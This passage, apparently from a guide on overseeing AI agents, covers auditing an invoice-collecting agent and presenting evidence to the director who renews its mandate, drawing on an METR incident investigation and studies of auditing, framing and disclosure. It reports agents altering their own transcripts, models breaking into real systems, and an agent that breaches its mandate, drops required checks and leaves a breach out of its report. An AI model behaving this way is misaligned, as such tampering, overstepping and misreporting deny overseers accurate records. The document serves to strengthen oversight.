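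METR tested whether it had the right transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and tracing each to the action that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity, because many had short gaps. An auditor of the invoice agent could run the same test by drawing 100 emails from the mail gateway and looking for each in the log. A sample of that size is enough to show whether a record is mostly complete, though it would probably miss a single deleted email.

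Agents had altered entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was small and obvious, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The terms of the investigation imposed other limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. These left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR couldn't collect data from OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. For a renewal, the missing questions would be among the most important, because the approver has to decide whether the same thing could happen next quarter.

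The AI agents that did the reading made mistakes that METR noticed only after some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the reading agents had lied but isn't confident it would have noticed. It also says nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without them.

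The invoice agent's audit is much smaller and has advantages that METR lacked. The finance director can decide in advance which records to keep, whereas an investigator who arrives after an incident has only the records the company kept. The director can also give the auditor direct access to the records and let the auditor pick the sample.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credit, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. Even without a fee, an auditor who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, and METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. METR says it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outside researchers again, and that this affected some of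 its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Money makes the problem worse, as a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat demonstrated. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required industrial plants to have their emissions audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator to change these terms for a random half of 473 plants:

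- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other engineers repeated a random selection of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Since auditors passed 93% of plants and only 41% complied, at most 44% of their reports of compliance can have been true. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both sets of terms, so a shortage of honest auditors can't explain it. Plants audited under the new terms then reduced their pollution by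 an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The researchers changed several terms together, so the experiment doesn't show clearly how much each contributed. A firm that wants the same benefit should probably adopt all of them, and most are cheap. The finance director or an audit committee, rather than the team that runs the agent, can choose the auditor and pay a fee that doesn't depend on renewal. A second person can repeat a random tenth of the checks. For the audit above, that means rechecking 70 actions, which would take about nine hours.

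The Gujarat result applies best to human auditors whom the agent's team or its supplier would otherwise hire. They would face the same temptation as the pollution auditors, and someone else can repeat their checks against the bank statement, much as a second measurement checked the pollution readings. The result applies less well to checks that call for judgement, such as whether a reminder was threatening, because two honest auditors may disagree. It applies least to AI models used as auditors, because a model doesn't depend on fees. Changing how the firm pays for the model won't correct its errors, but having a person repeat some of its checks will at least show how common those errors are.

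The fall in pollution is the result least certain to apply to AI agents. Plant managers could expect trouble from the regulator if an honest auditor reported them. An agent doesn't necessarily respond to an audit as the managers did, so any improvement would have to come mainly from the people who configure it or the developer who trains it.

Outside auditors matter less if the company that runs an agent judges itself strictly, and Anthropic's handling of its break-ins offers some evidence both for and against relying on that. On 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. The company found and published its own mistake, but anyone who had to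 decide in August whether to keep using the model had only the earlier, milder account.

Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR on terms that look more generous than OpenAI's. The investigation is to last eight weeks and can be extended. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

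### Self-ratings at the World Bank

The World Bank has compared self-reports with independent reviews for decades. When a project closes, the staff responsible for it write a completion report and rate the outcome on a six-point scale. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then reviews the report and gives its own rating. The group answers to the Bank's board, not the managers who run the projects.

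The two ratings usually agree. When they differ, the evaluators more often give the lower one, and the Bank calls the gap the "disconnect". The staff's ratings are fairly restrained compared with the Gujarat audits under the old terms, probably in part because staff know that someone will check them. A firm shouldn't assume that the threat of an audit will make an agent's report more accurate.

The comparison also understates the problem, because evaluators work mainly from the completion report and related documents and visit only a minority of projects in the field. If the staff didn't notice a failure or left it out of the report, both ratings may be too high. A checker who worked only from the invoice agent's report could miss failures in the same way.

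World Bank ratings are most relevant to the parts of a mandate that need judgement. The bank statement can show whether a customer received a discount, but judging whether "relations with late payers improved" is much more like rating a development project. For such claims, the firm could have the agent and an auditor rate the result on the same scale without seeing each other's ratings, and keep a record of both. After several renewals, it would know how far the agent's ratings tend to exceed the auditor's and could allow for the difference at the next renewal. If the firm changes the model, it has to start collecting these pairs again.

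## Presenting the evidence to the approver

By the end of September, the finance director can draw on the bank statement, the mail gateway's record, a summary of the log, an audit and the agent's own answers. Few directors would read all of that, so someone has to condense it into a page or two. That person can change the decision even if everything they write is true.

### One quarter written up twice

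Suppose these are the facts about the invoice agent's quarter:

- It collected £410,000 of the £500,000 overdue, including everything the largest debtor owed. Another £90,000 is unpaid.
- It sent reminders to 110 of the firm's 2,200 customers, and 11 of them then closed their accounts.
- An auditor checked all 400 high-consequence actions and found two breaches of the mandate. A random 300 of the other 11,600 actions contained none.
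- On 22 July it stopped checking disputed invoices against contracts.

Someone who wants to renew the mandate could write:

> The agent recovered 82% of the overdue debt, and the firm's largest debtor paid in full. Only 0.5% of the firm's customers closed their accounts after a reminder. The audit found two breaches in a quarter with 12,000 recorded actions.

Someone who wants to end it could write:

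> The agent broke its mandate twice in the 400 actions most likely to do serious harm. One in ten of the customers it chased closed their accounts. In July it stopped checking disputed invoices against contracts. After three months, £90,000 is still unpaid.

Both versions are true. They differ in four ways:

| Device | Version for renewal | Version against renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Measures up from nothing collected | Measures down from the full debt |
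| Order | Money first, breaches last | Breaches first, money last |
| Denominator | All 2,200 customers and all 12,000 actions | The 110 customers chased and the 400 riskiest actions |
| Silence | Leaves out the dropped contract checks | Leaves out the £410,000 and the clean random sample |

The 12,000 is probably the most misleading number here, because a reader could easily divide the two breaches by it and get a violation rate of 0.017%. The auditor checked only 700 of those actions, and the clean sample is compatible with a rate of nearly 1% among the rest. Dividing by the 400 instead would overstate the rate, because the firm picked those actions for their risk.

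### The same outcome in different words

Psychologists have tested the effect of the reference point by describing one outcome in two ways. In a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), people chose between responses to a disease. According to *CoBRA* (2025), which adapts such experiments to test language models, participants were more cautious when they read that 200 people would be saved than when they read that 400 would die, although the outcomes were the same. In another experiment, people were more likely to buy insurance when the description presented a risk as a possible loss instead of a missed gain.

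These experiments involved no AI. *CogBias* (2026) cites examples from medicine, shopping and public policy, and a meta-analysis that found moderate effects on average. It also cites two studies in which language models were about as sensitive to framing as people, and sometimes more so after training to follow instructions. A finance director who asks a model for a second opinion should therefore not assume that its answer will be unaffected by the wording.

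It isn't obvious how a given frame would affect a renewal decision. If the disease result applied here, "£90,000 unpaid" might make the director more willing to take a risk, perhaps by giving the agent wider powers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Knowing the subject may not do much to protect an approver from the influence of wording. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgements of true and false claims, some of them reworded, for example to sound emotional or prestigious. The wording affected how often they accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on true ones. This effect appeared among people who knew the topic well but not among those who knew little about it. This is weak evidence that expertise makes people more vulnerable, since the well-informed also accepted too many false claims in their original wording.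 But it gives no reason to think that an experienced director is immune.

### Knowing that you have heard one side

A director who reads only the agent's report at least knows that it comes from the agent. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether knowing this is enough. Their experiments also involved no AI.

The researchers gave 137 students six short legal cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read both sides' arguments. Some of the 137 read only one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them of this for every case. The arguments added no facts to the background that everyone read, and the missing arguments were fairly easy to guess. The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number.

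| Arguments read | Average prediction (votes for the plaintiff) | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Students who had read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side. They also gave slightly narrower ranges for their predictions than students who had read both sides, but were no more accurate. When another 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to almost 5. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which is also when an approver most needs help with a renewal.

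In the last experiment, asking students a simple question cut the bias by more than half. Half of the 149 students first rated whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the one-sided groups was 2.7 votes for these students and 7.1 for the others. On average, the students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so Brenner and colleagues think the bias comes mainly from not considering the other side at all.

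A finance director could likewise estimate in a minute how strong the best case against renewal is likely to be. But the estimate can only account for arguments that the director can imagine. For example, nobody could guess from a favourable report that two payment plans for one customer added up to nine months.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that emphasises a treatment's benefits, whether or not the writer means to mislead. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, measured its effect on 300 clinicians in a randomised trial. Each clinician read an abstract from a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant, half in a version with spin and half in a version without.

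Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest and uncertain, but these readers knew the field; according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, they included people who had written trial reports and people who had run trials. They also rated the trials with spin 0.59 points less rigorous, so some of them may have sensed a problem and still thought too highly of the treatment.

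Spin can also spread from one document to the next. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) found spin in about half of press releases and media coverage. The main factor associated with spin in a press release was spin in the abstract's conclusion. This is a correlation, and again the study did not involve AI, but it suggests that whoever prepares the renewal paper should not start from the agent's conclusion.

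### How AI-written summaries affect readers

Two recent experiments tested AI summaries directly. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

Xu and colleagues found that a summary moved attitudes towards the view it expressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with no summary. Summaries at the top moved attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, but placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Since a renewal is a decision rather than an attitude, this is weak evidence that the placement of the agent's account would matter.

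Order mattered more in an experiment on shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, that they might buy for a friend. Participants read the product description, then Amazon's AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had reversed some of the AI summaries by hand, for example by changing a camera's "fast" autofocus to "slow".

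In the fitted model, a summary moved attitudes about 0.9 points towards its verdict if it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points if it came after. Reviews had roughly the same influence in either position, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, participants leaned more towards the reviews.

Participants often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their ratings more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. So a director who feels unaffected by the agent's account may still have been influenced by it.

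The shoppers could read all four reviews in a minute or two and correct a bad first impression. A director who can't read 40,000 log entries has less chance to correct one. Having an expert edit the summary may not be enough. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites research in which experts accepted language models' suggestions without much revision.

The renewal paper should also state who wrote each part. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers couldn't reliably tell whether a person or a model had written a research abstract. When told which it was, they rated abstracts written by a model lower in quality than those written by people, with or without a model's edits. A label such as "reviewed by an analyst" could similarly lead the approver to trust sentences the analyst never checked, so it should specify what the analyst checked.

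### When silence should count as bad news

The economists Grossman and Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that a sceptical reader can interpret silence without any outside record. Suppose the firm has many agents, each of which has broken its mandate between zero and ten times, with every number equally likely. Each agent knows its number and can either prove it to the approver or leave it out of the report.

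1. If all the agents leave it out, the approver assumes the average of five breaches. Agents with fewer than five look better if they disclose, so they do.
2. Silence now means between five and ten breaches, or 7.5 on average. Agents with five, six or seven now gain by disclosing.
3. Silence now means eight, nine or ten. Agents with eight disclose, and then so do those with nine.
4. Only agents with ten breaches stay silent, and the approver can work out why.

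The argument holds for other distributions too. If the silent agents are those with at least k breaches, their average is higher than k unless they all have the maximum. The best of them therefore always gains by disclosing:

E[breaches | breaches ≥ k] > k.

If this worked in practice, the approver could read the agent's own report, assume the worst about anything missing, and rely on the agent to disclose everything better than that. But it depends on several assumptions:

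| Assumption | Does it hold for an agent's report? |
|---|---|
| The agent knows the fact | Not always, because it may have lost its early work from its context or never checked the result |
| The approver knows that the agent has something to disclose | Usually not, because a report that doesn't mention discounts may mean that there were none |
| The agent can disclose only the truth | No, because agents overclaim, although a second record can expose some false claims |
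| Disclosure costs nothing | No, because every extra line takes up the approver's time |
| The agent wants to look good and expects a sceptical reader | Unknown |
| The approver assumes the worst about silence | Often not |

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple game. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, who then acted. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players were right on average about how recipients would act, so withholding bad news was a reasonable strategy. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

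A director who renews an agent's mandate every quarter gets feedback at most four times a year, and only if an audit finds what the agent's report left out. It would help to show the director what the audit found missing from last quarter's report.

A director who assumed the worst about every gap would never renew anything, though, because any readable report leaves out most of the agent's actions. The firm can make omissions more informative by giving the agent fixed questions. If the form asks about discounts and the agent leaves that line blank, the director can treat the blank as bad news until someone checks. Fixed questions don't help with topics that nobody thought to list. If the form doesn't ask about closed accounts, the director may never hear about the eleven customers.

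### How people check an agent's work

Approvers who are given the full record may still miss its problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays its steps with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

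In the first study, participants used the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often (six times), the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that recorded the agent adding three items to an order, although the browser showed that it had added two.

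The second study compared three ways of presenting an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of assumptions the agent had made.

| Layout | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Linked text | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
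| Checklist | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best but took longest. Each layout came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An orderly account of how the invoice agent worked could reassure a director in the same way.

For the final study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full record and compared it with the ordinary display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements. Judging from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came entirely from right answers.

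Participants did become more confident. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the new one. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy includes a moderate loss as well as a large gain, and the interval for the change in confidence when participants missed an error barely excludes zero.

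The researchers filled in the checklist by hand but followed the agent's record even where it was wrong, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence. In a renewal paper, a checker should tick a line only after looking at a record from outside the agent.

### Choosing a layout

None of these experiments tested a renewal paper, so any recommended layout relies partly on inference.

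| Choice | Closest test | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Put the agent's account last | AI summaries influenced shoppers less after they had read the reviews | Approvers will react similarly to an agent's account |
| Use fixed fields for facts | A checklist did best in a study of 12 people, with different tasks for each layout | Blank fields will make omissions easier to notice |
| List discrepancies separately | None | Approvers will overlook fewer of them |
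| Ask for a provisional view before the agent's account | Rating the missing side reduced bias among students | Writing down a view will limit the account's influence |

The case for putting the agent's account last is reasonable but not conclusive. In the first experiment by Brenner and colleagues, half of the students who read both sides started with the plaintiff and half with the defendant, and the order had no reliable effect. Some Magentic-UI users also struggled to understand a checklist without an account of what the agent had done. To help with this, the approver's paper can start with one line on the agent's task, which someone other than the agent can write.

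Whatever replaces the agent's account at the top of the page may also have too much influence. Opening with two breaches could bias the director against renewal, just as opening with the largest debtor could bias the director towards it. It is fairer to start with the results the firm agreed in July to measure, whether they are good or bad. Agreeing on the fields in advance also fixes the reference points and denominators. If a field is defined as closed accounts as a share of customers who received reminders, nobody can change the denominator to all 2,200 customers in October.

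Fixed fields can leave out details. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a model preserved fewer of them when it filled in a form than when it wrote a chronological account. Fields work best for amounts, dates and breaches, but the agent needs a few lines of free prose to explain why it refused a payment plan.

A separate list of discrepancies would save the director from having to compare the agent's account with the record. Users of Magentic-UI wanted the display to distinguish information that contradicted an answer from information the agent hadn't found. A short list can be falsely reassuring if the checker compared only a few claims, so the list should state how many it compared.

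The director records a provisional view before reading the agent's account so that the account's influence on the decision is visible. If the director first wants to end the mandate and then wants to extend it, the form can include a question about which fact made the difference. A good answer would be a new fact that someone can check. A director who has committed to a view in writing may defend it against good evidence, so the form should label the view provisional and include a space for the strongest argument against it.

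A firm with many agents could test whether the order of the papers affects renewal decisions. Two people would decide each renewal independently after reading the same papers, sometimes in the same order and sometimes in different orders. If they disagreed much more often when the order differed, the order would be affecting their decisions.

### A sample page

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should compile this page. The director fills in part 6 before reading the agent's account, which could go on the back.

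| Part | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Extend, change or end the invoice agent's mandate from 1 October | Mandate of 1 July, version 1 |
| 2. Agreed results | Collected £410,000 of £500,000; £90,000 unpaid on 14 invoices, three of them with the solicitor | Bank, ledger and handover email |
| | 11 of the 110 customers who received reminders closed their accounts | Mail gateway and accounts system |
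| | No contract checks on disputed invoices after 22 July | Agent's log |
| 3. Audit | All 400 high-consequence actions checked: two breaches (a 5% discount, and two plans for one customer totalling nine months) | Auditor |
| | 300 of the other 11,600 checked at random: no breaches, but a rate of nearly 1% is still possible | Auditor |
| 4. Discrepancies | The agent reported the discount but not the nine-month arrangement | Agent's account and auditor |
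| | August emails: five in the gateway's record but not the log, three in the log but not the gateway's record | Comparison of all August emails |
| 5. Not established | Why the 11 customers left; why the August records differ; whether the dropped checks led to wrong demands | Compiler |
| 6. Provisional view | Extend / change / end, because: ______ Strongest argument against this: ______ | Director |
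| 7. Agent's account | "I stopped checking disputed invoices against contracts because it took too long." Reason unverified | Agent |
| | "I offered one customer 5% off on 9 August." Matches the sent email | Agent; checked by the auditor |
| 8. Final decision | Extend / change / end. Fact in part 7 that changed my view, if any: ______ | Director |
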